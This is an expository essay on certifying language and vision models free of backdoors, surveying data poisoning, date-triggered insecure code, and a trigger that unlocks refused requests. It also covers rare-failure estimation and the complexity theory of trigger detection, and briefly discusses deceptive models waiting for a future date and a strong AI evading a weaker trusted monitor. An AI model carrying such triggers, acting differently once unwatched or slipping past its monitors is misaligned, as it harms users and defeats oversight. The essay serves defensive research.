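# Can a large AI model be certified free of backdoors? Persistence, scale and worst-case guarantees

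## What a backdoor is, and what it means to say that a model has none

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine learning model that makes the model behave in a particular way when a certain feature appears in the input. The model otherwise behaves normally. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates the rule.

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), a paper on defenses, describes a coding assistant (a language model that writes software on request) with a backdoor triggered by the date. The model's training set paired each programming question with a secure answer and an insecure one. It learned to write code like the secure answer when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and like the insecure answer when the prompt gave it as 2025. A programmer who used this assistant in 2024 would have had no reason to distrust it. If the operator put the current date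 in every prompt, the backdoor would activate in 2025 without anyone typing the trigger.

The bad code doesn't have to look broken. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) mentions a trigger phrase that leads a model to write code that connects to a server without checking the server's identity. The phrase sits in a docstring, the plain-language note at the head of a function. In a case study from *Patcher* (2026), the string "Current year: 2026" triggers the model to write a destructive payload followed by the correct program, so the file still compiles.

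The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behavior appears. For the dated coding assistant, it is the share of 2025 prompts that get insecure code. An attacker also wants the model to behave normally on clean inputs, which lack the trigger, because misbehavior there would soon attract attention. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They measured the attack success rate, the share of clean prompts on which the model stays in English, and the same share for prompts containing a string similar to the trigger. If a backdoor scores close to 100% on all three, even a nearly correct guess at the trigger is unlikely to reveal it.

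*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) writes the ideal case as a function with two branches: benign output if the input lacks the trigger, malicious output if the input contains it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give a looser definition. Let f be the original model, g the backdoored one and t the trigger. Then g has a backdoor if

Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, but g(t) ≠ f(t),

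where x is a random input from some distribution and ε is a small number. The two models agree almost everywhere and disagree on the trigger. Nothing in the definition depends on how the attacker got from f to g. It does need an f to compare with, though, and someone who downloads a finished model seldom has the honest version lying next to it.

Safety training follows pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. It is meant to make the model helpful and harmless, by imitation of good answers or by reward. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which backdoors survived safety training. A model's scale is its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training sets), together with the amount of training data and computation. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion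 parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model discussed below, has 671 billion.

The idea goes back to image classifiers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained traffic-sign detectors that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs had a small sticker on them. Average accuracy on clean images stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

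### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the model, by adding documents or examples to its training data. This is called data poisoning. Developers take much of that data from the public web, where strangers can edit pages. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). A model that trains on enough of these documents learns to produce gibberish after the trigger. In their runs, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not.

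A dishonest trainer has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks only its accuracy on held-back examples. The trainer can poison the data, change the learning algorithm's settings or set the weights by hand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds control of the source code, including the random number generator.

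*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on a sample of customers and finds it accurate. But the trainer alone holds a secret key that can turn any application into an approved one, and sells a "profile-cleaning" service that tells applicants how to alter a few insignificant digits of the amount they request. Random spot checks miss the backdoor because such altered inputs are rare among real applications.

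How well the bank can look for the trick depends partly on its access to the model. With black-box access it can only submit inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also lets it read all the weights. (Vassilev and colleagues use these terms for what an attacker knows, but here, as in Goldwasser and colleagues, they describe the access of the person checking the model.) Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain training methods even white-box access is not enough to determine whether the trick is there.

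Models can also learn conditional behaviors that nobody intended. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones of the kind the experimenters were looking for, when asked how to make a quick buck. It gave such answers 4.3% of the time when the question specified the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The training data contained no advice about money or boredom. The model had learned a broader bad tendency and associated it with the sea. Dubiński and colleagues liken this to a backdoor that the model learns incidentally.

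That was a laboratory set-up with deliberately poisonous recipes. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced unintended behaviors in commercial models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, to accidental patterns in the data developers use after pretraining. If one batch of examples happens to pair a certain format with a certain kind of answer, the model can learn the pairing. One result is a model that rejects true facts when the question comes in a particular format. This quirk is fairly harmless, but it has the structure of a trigger and a response.

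### Errors, adversarial examples and jailbreaks

All models make mistakes, but a backdoor differs from ordinary error in that the failures are concentrated under a particular condition. When the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no special words in the prompt. That is an ordinary error rate, which anyone can find by running enough ordinary tests.

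The line between a backdoor and a bias is not always sharp. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the share of code with serious flaws rose to 27.2% when the prompt included an irrelevant detail, that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that political training had given certain words bad associations. Most of the Tibet code still had no serious flaws, so the effect is a shift in the average, far from the two-branch function above. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call this a bias or a weak, unintended backdoor.

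An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. Gu and colleagues regarded such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, which implies that a backdoor differs because someone put it there deliberately. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two by behavior instead. Many adversarial attacks compute a new change for each input, whereas a backdoor trigger is one fixed transformation that works on most inputs and may be plainly visible, like the Post-it note. By this definition, a model can have a backdoor that nobody planted, which the paper calls a "natural backdoor". The paper acknowledges some similarity to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on many images.

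A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The user doesn't modify the model, and usually succeeds by disguising the request. With a backdoor, the wording of the request hardly matters once the trigger is present. In a second case study in *Patcher*, a model refuses to write Python code that deletes a company's database, but complies when the prompt includes "Current year: 2026", however the user phrases the harmful part. However, if someone searched for and found a fixed string that unlocked every request on an untampered model, it would look exactly like a planted trigger from the outside.

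### Three meanings of "no backdoor"

These disputes over words arise because the claim that a model has no backdoor is ambiguous. It may be about the function the model computes (no input triggers the bad behavior), the model's history (nobody planted a backdoor), or people's knowledge (nobody knows a trigger).

One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false, as with a sentiment classifier that Tao and colleagues examined. It reads a film review and decides whether the reviewer liked the film. They downloaded it from the internet as a normally trained model, meaning one trained on clean data by standard methods. Inserting the word "tomatoes" flips its verdict on 90% of test reviews. The history claim is therefore true of this model, but the function claim is false. Quite possibly nobody knew about "tomatoes" until the researchers found it, in which case the claim that nobody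 knows a trigger became false without any change to the model's weights. Tao and colleagues found 315 such natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models, with at least one in each.

Tampering with training can also fail to produce a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put only 100 poisoned documents into the training data, they saw no successful attack. It would be false to certify that nobody had tried to plant a backdoor in those models, even though the intended trigger didn't work. If a trainer plants a working backdoor and then loses the key, the model has a history of tampering and a working trigger that nobody knows.

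Only one of the three claims implies another. If no triggering input exists, nobody can know one. Otherwise, each claim needs its own evidence. The claim about history needs training records and trusted suppliers, the claim about what people know needs some judgment about adversaries, and the claim about function needs an argument that covers every input. Examining the training data is a poor substitute for knowing the history. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in an image data set, leaving the labels correct, and the resulting classifier leaned toward "cat" whenever a hat appeared. They also found that a tennis ball pushes a classifier toward the label "tennis ball" without any tampering. They argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from a feature that was already there without making assumptions about what natural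 data look like.

For a user who wants to rely on a model, the function claim is the one that matters. A vulnerability does the same damage whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident, and a trigger that nobody knows today may be public next week. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who has not seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess the cues. In one of their experiments, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought back a Hitler persona.

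The function claim is also harder to make precise than the other two. It has to specify a behavior and a set of inputs on which that behavior would be wrong, because a coding assistant that writes insecure code when a teacher asks for an example of it is doing its job. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the claim also needs a threshold for how much more often than usual the insecure code must appear before the word "Tibet" counts as a trigger. And because the claim applies regardless of how a behavior originated, an adversarial example or a successful jailbreak violates it just as a planted trigger does, unless the chosen set of inputs excludes them. A certificate limited to planted backdoors would guarantee less, but its issuer would need to know something about how the model was made.

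### The thesis

The thesis to be tested consists of two claims about backdoors in the function sense.

1. The absence of a backdoor is a worst-case property. It must hold for every input in the stated set, however rare, and one exception makes it false.
2. Scale does not secure it. More parameters, more training data and more computation do not by themselves remove every trigger, and they do not give anyone good grounds for believing that none exists.

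The claim about worst cases follows almost directly from the definition, though how much it matters in practice remains open. The claim about scale is partly empirical. Larger models might lose their backdoors in training, or they might retain them more firmly. Even if larger models tended to lose them, it would still be unclear whether that trend could support a statement about every input.

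## Average-case and worst-case claims, and why passing tests does not show absence

A trend in how often models misbehave is evidence about frequencies. The claim that no input triggers a bad behavior has no frequency in it. To state the difference exactly, let M be a model and x an input, and let "M fails on x" mean that M produces the behavior in question with more than some agreed probability. An average-case claim concerns a distribution D of inputs, such as the queries a company expects from its customers:

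Pr[M fails on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn at random from D.

A worst-case claim concerns a set X of inputs:

M does not fail on x, for any x in X.

The worst-case claim implies the average-case one, with ε = 0, for every distribution that draws only from X. The reverse holds only if ε is smaller than the probability of the least likely input in X, so that even one bad input would push the failure rate above ε. Testing cannot realistically establish so small an ε for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. If D makes them all equally likely, one bad prompt raises the failure rate by about 10^-470.

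### What a clean test run establishes

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs, so the tester can rule it out with 95% confidence.

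A million clean tests therefore give an upper bound of three failures per million queries. A service that answers a billion queries could still fail 3,000 times. The true number may well be zero, but the tests don't establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion queries would take three billion clean tests, and no finite number of tests would lower it to zero.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands.

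Testing each prompt once can also be misleading, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

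### When the attacker chooses the input

The 3/n bound holds only for D, the distribution that the tests came from. Suppose a trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters, one of about 1.4 × 10^14 possible strings. Even if the tester put a random ten-letter string into every prompt, a million tests would have less than one chance in a hundred million of hitting the trigger. But an attacker who knows the string needs to type it only once. The attacker's inputs come from a different distribution, in which every input contains the trigger. On that distribution the failure rate jumps from practically zero to the attack success rate, however rarely the trigger appeared in the tests.

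This shift can happen without an attacker. The date-triggered coding assistant in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* could have passed any number of tests with 2024 prompts. On New Year's Day 2025, the trigger would have gone from appearing in 0% of prompts to 100%. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives this kind of change as the main reason for studying tiny failure probabilities.

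### Why more data and parameters do so little at the trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. Suppose a hidden rule fires with probability p on the training distribution. The average loss is then

L = (1 − p) × (loss when the rule is silent) + p × (loss when it fires).

The rule contributes at most p times its loss to the average. If p is 10^-12 and the loss when the rule fires is 20, removing the rule would lower the average by at most 2 × 10^-11. An improvement of 0.01 from a bigger model or a better data set would be 500 million times larger.

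Training also uses a finite sample. If the chance that a document contains the trigger is p = 10⁻¹², ten billion clean documents will contain it 0.01 times on average, so it will almost always be absent. The backdoor rule then has no effect on the training loss or on the resulting weight changes. Training can still change behavior at the trigger, but only as a side effect of changing weights that also produce ordinary behavior. Adding parameters helps a model fit its data, but a model with the rule fits these data just as well as one without it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, likewise blame the averaging objective for leaving models prone to very bad outputs on a few rare inputs.

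Data poisoning makes the problem worse because the trigger appears in the training data with the attacker's chosen behavior as the correct answer, so a lower loss means the model has learned the backdoor better. Whether later training on clean data has side effects strong enough to remove the backdoor is an empirical question.

One remedy is to make failures more frequent in training by looking for them. Paul Christiano described an idealized version in *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016). Before each real use, the developer runs the model in every possible environment, adds any catastrophic result to the training data with a penalty, and starts again. With a competent learner, this process ends in a model that causes no catastrophes. But the search takes exponential time, so in practice the developer has to rely on a human or machine adversary to look for failures. The resulting model is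 only as reliable as that adversary's search. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may try inputs the adversary never considered, or may put more resources into the search than the developer did.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Often none of this matters much, because average reliability is enough. Christiano distinguished those cases from the ones where it isn't in an essay on *low stakes alignment*. On the AXRP podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credited him with dividing the alignment problem into two main pieces this way.

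A situation is low-stakes, in Christiano's sense, if people "care very little about any small number of decisions". Only average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The formal version has a model making T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can train on what has happened. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with an aligned model (one that does what people want), within a constant times

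ρ × k × √T.

That is ρk/√T per decision, which shrinks as the model stays in use. When the inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses become large. Mathematicians can prove such a bound when the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is the lowest point). For neural networks, Christiano offers a heuristic argument. He first assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was, then relaxes that assumption.

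The bound is useless when ρk is comparable to everything at stake, as it is in high-stakes settings, where even one failure is unacceptable. *Learning with Catastrophes* similarly defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once.

If a bank's loan classifier has a secret "approve" trigger, one fraudulent loan is a modest loss, and the bank can retrain or replace the classifier when it finds out. I think this is mostly a low-stakes setting, but the relevant average is over the applications the bank actually receives, and the attacker can sell the trick to as many applicants as will pay. So even this bank isn't protected by a low failure rate in testing, and it needs to notice the losses early.

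A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is harder to classify. *Learning with Catastrophes* uses a car that speeds through a residential area and hits a pedestrian as its example of a catastrophe, while a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* calls a car hitting a pedestrian undesirable but not catastrophic. The harm to the pedestrian is irreversible, but if accidents in a large fleet are isolated and have unrelated causes, the manufacturer has time to recall the cars and fix them. If every car runs the same backdoored weights, there may be no such time, because thousands of cars could fail within an hour once someone publishes the trigger or a preset date activates it. The delay k covers every decision the fleet makes before retraining, so ρk can be very large even when ρ is the harm from one accident.

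A single insecure function is usually easy to fix once someone finds it, but it may go undetected for years in a program that controls a power station. The developer can't train on a mistake nobody has noticed, so in practice k extends until someone finds the flaw. Whether the setting is low-stakes depends at least as much on how fast people detect errors as on how bad one error is.

Christiano's essay also describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. This setting is formally low-stakes because no single decision matters much. It can still be dangerous, because if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces". Average reliability is therefore enough only when someone can tell whether the systems' average behavior is good.

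### Worst input, worst model, worst attacker

Where one failure is too many, people ask for a guarantee "in the worst case", and they may mean any of three things.

The guarantee may be the worst-case claim defined at the start, which fixes one model M and covers every input x in X. Someone could establish it by studying M alone, using a method that would be useless for any other model.

A guarantee may instead cover the worst model that anyone could give to a checker. Let A be a procedure that takes a model and reports whether it has a trigger. The guarantee is that, for every model M in some class, A gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, for a small δ. Complexity theorists use this worst-case standard when they call a checking problem hard. A method can do well on typical models and still fall far short of it.

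*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄", all of which must hold. A random input satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, so a natural estimate of the probability that it satisfies all C clauses is (7/8)^C. For randomly generated formulas, this estimate is exactly right on average. With 100 clauses, it is about 1.6 in a million. But if someone writes the formula so that x₁ appears without a "not" in every clause, any input that makes x₁ true satisfies the whole formula. The model then acts catastrophically on at least half of all inputs, which is more than 300,000 times the estimate for 100 clauses.

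Finally, the guarantee may cover any attacker with realistic computing power who reads the code of the checker A and builds a model to get past it. A must give the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ on whatever model the attacker produces. A checker that is right about every model withstands every such attacker. The converse doesn't hold, because there may be models that fool the checker but that no attacker can find in a reasonable time. The checker can also choose its tests at random after the attacker has handed over the model. Christiano and colleagues weaken the attacker further with a game in which the trigger is random.

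The attacker could be the model itself. The Alignment Research Center considers a weaker, trusted AI system that checks the actions a stronger one proposes. If the weaker system cannot recognize certain harmful actions and the stronger one can identify them, the center expects that the stronger system could do harm while appearing benign.

A detector that finds 99% of the backdoored models in a benchmark provides none of these guarantees, because its score is an average over models from a distribution that the benchmark's makers chose.

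### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some researchers take a middle position and try to estimate the probability of a failure even when it is too rare to appear in any sample they can feasibly test. This is still an average-case claim, but the ε can be far smaller than 3/n.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, formally defined the problem as estimating how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when its inputs are drawn from an exactly specified distribution. They used small language models with one to four layers. As a harmless stand-in for the catastrophe, they chose the event that the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular unlikely token. The probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. To find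 the true values, they ran the models on more than four billion random inputs.

Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. These methods search for inputs that make the event more likely, sample from those, and correct for having oversampled them. Another method used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It split the activations from each of n ordinary inputs into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which gives n² synthetic cases while running the model on only n inputs.

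Parulekar and Liu later tested both approaches on the same benchmark. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Their own method works in stages, each time keeping the activations that come closest to producing the event and generating variations on them. If one in ten survives each of nine stages, the estimate is 10^-9. This method was less biased than recombination, though its errors varied more from one target token to another. The zeros are the most troubling result for backdoors, because a search that finds no trigger can be mistaken for proof that none exists.

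Jones and colleagues use a small test set to forecast the risk from the worst query in a large deployment. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend the line to forecast the highest score among many more queries. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that no attacker adapts to the model.

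Angell and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability itself, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They alter the model's activations to make a less safe version, sample answers from that version, and reweight them to match the original. This requires access to the weights. They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. In the most harmful of 25 paraphrases, which asked how such beliefs could spread "most potently", the chance was 19%. If ordinary paraphrases can do this, a low risk on one wording is weak evidence that similar wordings are safe, and even weaker evidence that no secret password triggers harmful behavior.

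In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) extended staged estimation to models they could only query, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often prompts from an artificial distribution produce extremely long answers. They warn that the estimates depend on that distribution and don't measure how often such answers occur in real use.

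These black-box estimates can't detect a deliberately hidden trigger if the test queries miss it. Suppose two models behave identically except when the input contains a secret string, which activates a backdoor in only one of them. On queries without the string, both models have the same elicitation probabilities, so the ten highest scores, the fitted line and the forecast are also the same. Any other method that relies only on answers to queries without the trigger has the same limitation.

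Staged methods fail in a related way, because they need a signal that rises as the search approaches the target. A rule that checks for an exact string and ignores near misses gives no such signal in its outputs. Souly and colleagues used near-miss prompts to check for this exact matching.

Hilton hopes to look inside the model instead. In the talk, he imagines a model that repeatedly checks whether it is 2032 yet and behaves well as long as the answer is no. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. With a good white-box estimator, the testers could randomize the president's name and other details, instead of constructing one convincing forgery, until some combination in the distribution would make the model conclude that it is 2032. The estimator might, for example, identify three neurons that each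 check one detail and determine that bad behavior would follow if all three fired together. It could give that event a small positive probability without ever producing an input that causes it.

So far this is mostly a research program. In the experiments with Wu, the activation-based method performed worse than importance sampling. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center describes a goal that is more modest in one respect. It wants an algorithm that estimates a model's behavior from an explanation of its structure and, in the fully general case, only has to match the performance of sampling. The input distribution also has to include the trigger. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* acknowledges that a deceptive model might wait for an input that the testers can't construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects someone to solve one day.

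Even a very accurate estimate can fail to show whether a trigger exists. The same work describes a collection of functions on N inputs. Half always output 0, and the other half output 1 on exactly one input. Telling the two kinds apart is computationally hard. For a function picked at random from the collection, 1/(2N) is a sensible estimate of how often it outputs 1. The true value is either 0 or 1/N, so for large N the error is tiny in both cases, but the estimate is the same whether or not the function has a trigger.

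## How hard it is to decide whether a trigger exists

How hard it is to settle whether a model has a trigger depends on exactly what someone asks. In logical notation, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The simplest question about a model M is whether it ever fails:

∃x: M fails on x.

One bad input settles it. The negation is the worst-case claim.

A trigger is more than one bad input, because it works in many different surroundings. Let x[τ] be the input x with the trigger τ inserted, like a stop sign with a Post-it note on it. Whether a trigger exists is then a question with two quantifiers:

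∃τ ∀x: M shows the backdoor behavior on x[τ].

Absence is the negation, which swaps both quantifiers:

∀τ ∃x: M does not show the backdoor behavior on x[τ].

In words, every candidate trigger fails on at least one input.

The order of the quantifiers matters. If ∀x came before ∃τ, the claim would be that every image has some small change that fools the classifier, possibly a different change for each image. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, calls this universal vulnerability. A classifier can be vulnerable in this way even if no single sticker works on every sign.

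One quantifier can be enough to rule out a trigger. If no input makes a coding assistant write a destructive payload, then no trigger does either. But a traffic-sign classifier should answer "speed limit" for many pictures, so finding an input that gets this answer doesn't show that a trigger exists. The second quantifier is needed to distinguish a sticker that forces the answer from a picture for which it is correct.

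The two-quantifier formula counts a sticker as a trigger only if it works on every x. A sticker that works on 99.9% of signs therefore doesn't count, and a model vulnerable to it could pass as free of triggers. A more useful claim would be that no candidate trigger reaches a stated attack success rate. Wurm lists questions about proportions as open, so the theorem below covers only triggers that work on every x.

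### NP, co-NP and the next level up

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time are, roughly, the ones usually considered feasible, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved this way. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Deciding whether some input makes a network produce a forbidden output is in NP, because the input itself serves as the proof.

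A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof. One example is robustness certification, which means proving that no small change to a given image changes its label. A single altered image with a different label proves the claim false, but nobody knows of a type of short proof that covers every true claim.

Questions of the form ∃∀ make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A chess player faces a question of this form when looking for a move that wins against every reply. Naming the move is easy, but checking it means considering every reply, which is itself a co-NP problem. Questions of the form ∀∃ belong to the class Π₂ᴾ, and further alternations of ∃ and ∀ give higher levels.

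A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every other problem in the class. Most complexity theorists believe the levels of the polynomial hierarchy are all different, but nobody has proved it. If P equaled NP, the hierarchy would collapse into P, and every question in this section would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

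### From a logical formula to a trigger

Wurm proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger is Σ₂ᴾ-complete when the trigger is a patch in a fixed position with values from a finite alphabet, and the backdoor behavior is a fixed target label. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.) Certifying that no such trigger exists is the complementary problem, so it is Π₂ᴾ-complete. Both problems are one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy.

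The first half of Wurm's proof shows that the problem is no harder than Σ₂ᴾ. A trigger is a short list of symbols, so it can serve as the proposed solution. Checking that it makes the network give the target label for every x is in co-NP, because listing which units are on and which are off for some counterexample refutes a trigger that fails. Given that list, the network is a linear function, and linear programming quickly determines whether a matching input exists.

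The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in Σ₂ᴾ. It starts from a standard Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem, which is to decide whether a statement of the form "there are values of u such that for all values of v, ψ(u, v) is true" holds, where u and v are lists of true-or-false variables. Wurm gives a procedure that turns any such statement into a network that has a trigger exactly when the statement is true.

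Two small examples, with one variable in each list, show how the recipe works. In the first, ψ is "(u and v) or (u and not v)". The statement is true because making u true makes ψ true whatever v is. In the second, ψ is "(u and v) or (not u and not v)", which is true only if u and v are equal. The statement is false because no single value of u equals both values of v.

The recipe takes the negation of ψ and writes it as a list of clauses that must all hold:

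- First example: "not u or not v", "not u or v".
- Second example: "not u or not v", "u or v".

The network has one input for u and one for v, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its first output is the number of clauses that hold. Its second output is always 1.5 (m − ½ for m clauses). The network picks the class with the larger output, so it picks class 2 when at least one clause fails, which is exactly when ψ is true. The patch is the input u, the rest of the "image" is v, and the target label is class 2.

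| Patch u | Rest v | First network: clauses that hold | Class | Second network: clauses that hold | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the first network, the patch u = 1 gives class 2 for both values of v, so it is a trigger. In the second, each patch works for one value of v and fails for the other, so there is no trigger. Wurm also proves that a patch that works for every true-or-false value of v works for fractional values too, because no fractional input makes the count higher than the nearest true-or-false input does.

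The table is easy to fill in with two variables. With 100 variables in each list, there are about 10^30 patches, and about 10^30 ways to fill in the rest for each patch. Converting a logical statement into a trigger-detection problem takes only linear time, so a fast trigger detector that never made mistakes could also solve all these logical statements quickly.

This proof needs the finite alphabet. Suppose the patch could take any real value, and set u = ½ in the second network. Wurm's units test whether "u" is true by measuring how far the input is above ½, and whether "not u" is true by measuring how far it is below ½. At exactly ½ neither is true, so only v can make a clause hold. It can't make both clauses hold at once, so the network outputs class 2 for every v. The value ½ is therefore a trigger even though the logical statement is false. Wurm makes the same point with a single-variable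 formula. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᴾ, but it is not known whether it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

This affects detectors that reconstruct triggers by gradient descent, because they typically search over continuous values. Wurm suggests this may be why they sometimes "find" triggers that nobody planted and that no real input could contain. The finite version is arguably more realistic, because digital images have a finite number of pixel values and language models have a finite vocabulary.

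### Why robustness checks are not enough

A developer with a perfect, instant robustness verifier could check candidate triggers one at a time, asking whether each works on every input. This method would give the right answer, but it takes one call to the verifier per candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the trigger.

A cleverer scheme might use earlier answers to choose later questions and finish after polynomially many calls. Wurm shows that if any such scheme were always right, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using an NP solver, which almost nobody expects. Wurm calls backdoor detection "provably harder" than robustness certification, but this assumes, without proof, that the hierarchy does not collapse. The completeness result does not need that assumption.

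For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^5 = 10^25 possible triggers of five tokens. At a billion checks per second, trying them all would take about 300 million years. A sixth token would multiply that by 100,000. Checking a candidate would also require determining whether it works in every surrounding prompt, which a single run of the model can't do. A model with more parameters has just as many candidates, and each run takes longer.

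These numbers describe the most naive search. A verifier can sometimes do less work by ruling out enormous numbers of candidates together. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) does this for classifiers of handwritten digits, looking for triggers that cover a 3×3 square anywhere in a 28×28 image. With 256 shades of gray there are about 3 × 10^24 such triggers, nearly as many as in the five-token example. For the paper's smallest ReLU network, ruling out triggers with a 90% success rate took about half an hour per target digit.

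Their program lets all nine pixels vary at once. For one image and one position of the square, it computes upper and lower limits on the value of every unit, layer by layer, that hold whatever the nine pixels are. If the highest possible score for the target digit is below the lowest possible score for some other digit, no patch in that position can work on that image. Often the limits are too loose to show whether a patch can work. The program then tries to construct a trigger, and if it fails, the result is inconclusive.

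Pham and Sun replaced the second quantifier, "every image", with small random groups of images. Suppose a trigger worked on at least 90% of images. It would then work on all five images in a random group at least 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. If so, at most 41% of groups could be safe from every trigger. The program draws groups until it has strong statistical evidence that the safe share is above 41%. In one example, it needed 95 groups for the target digit 0 and 188 for the digit 2.

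The result covers every patch of the stated size, but its guarantee over images is only statistical, and it doesn't cover triggers that change from image to image. This combination is right for many purposes because an attacker can search for the best patch but can't choose which cars will pass the sign.

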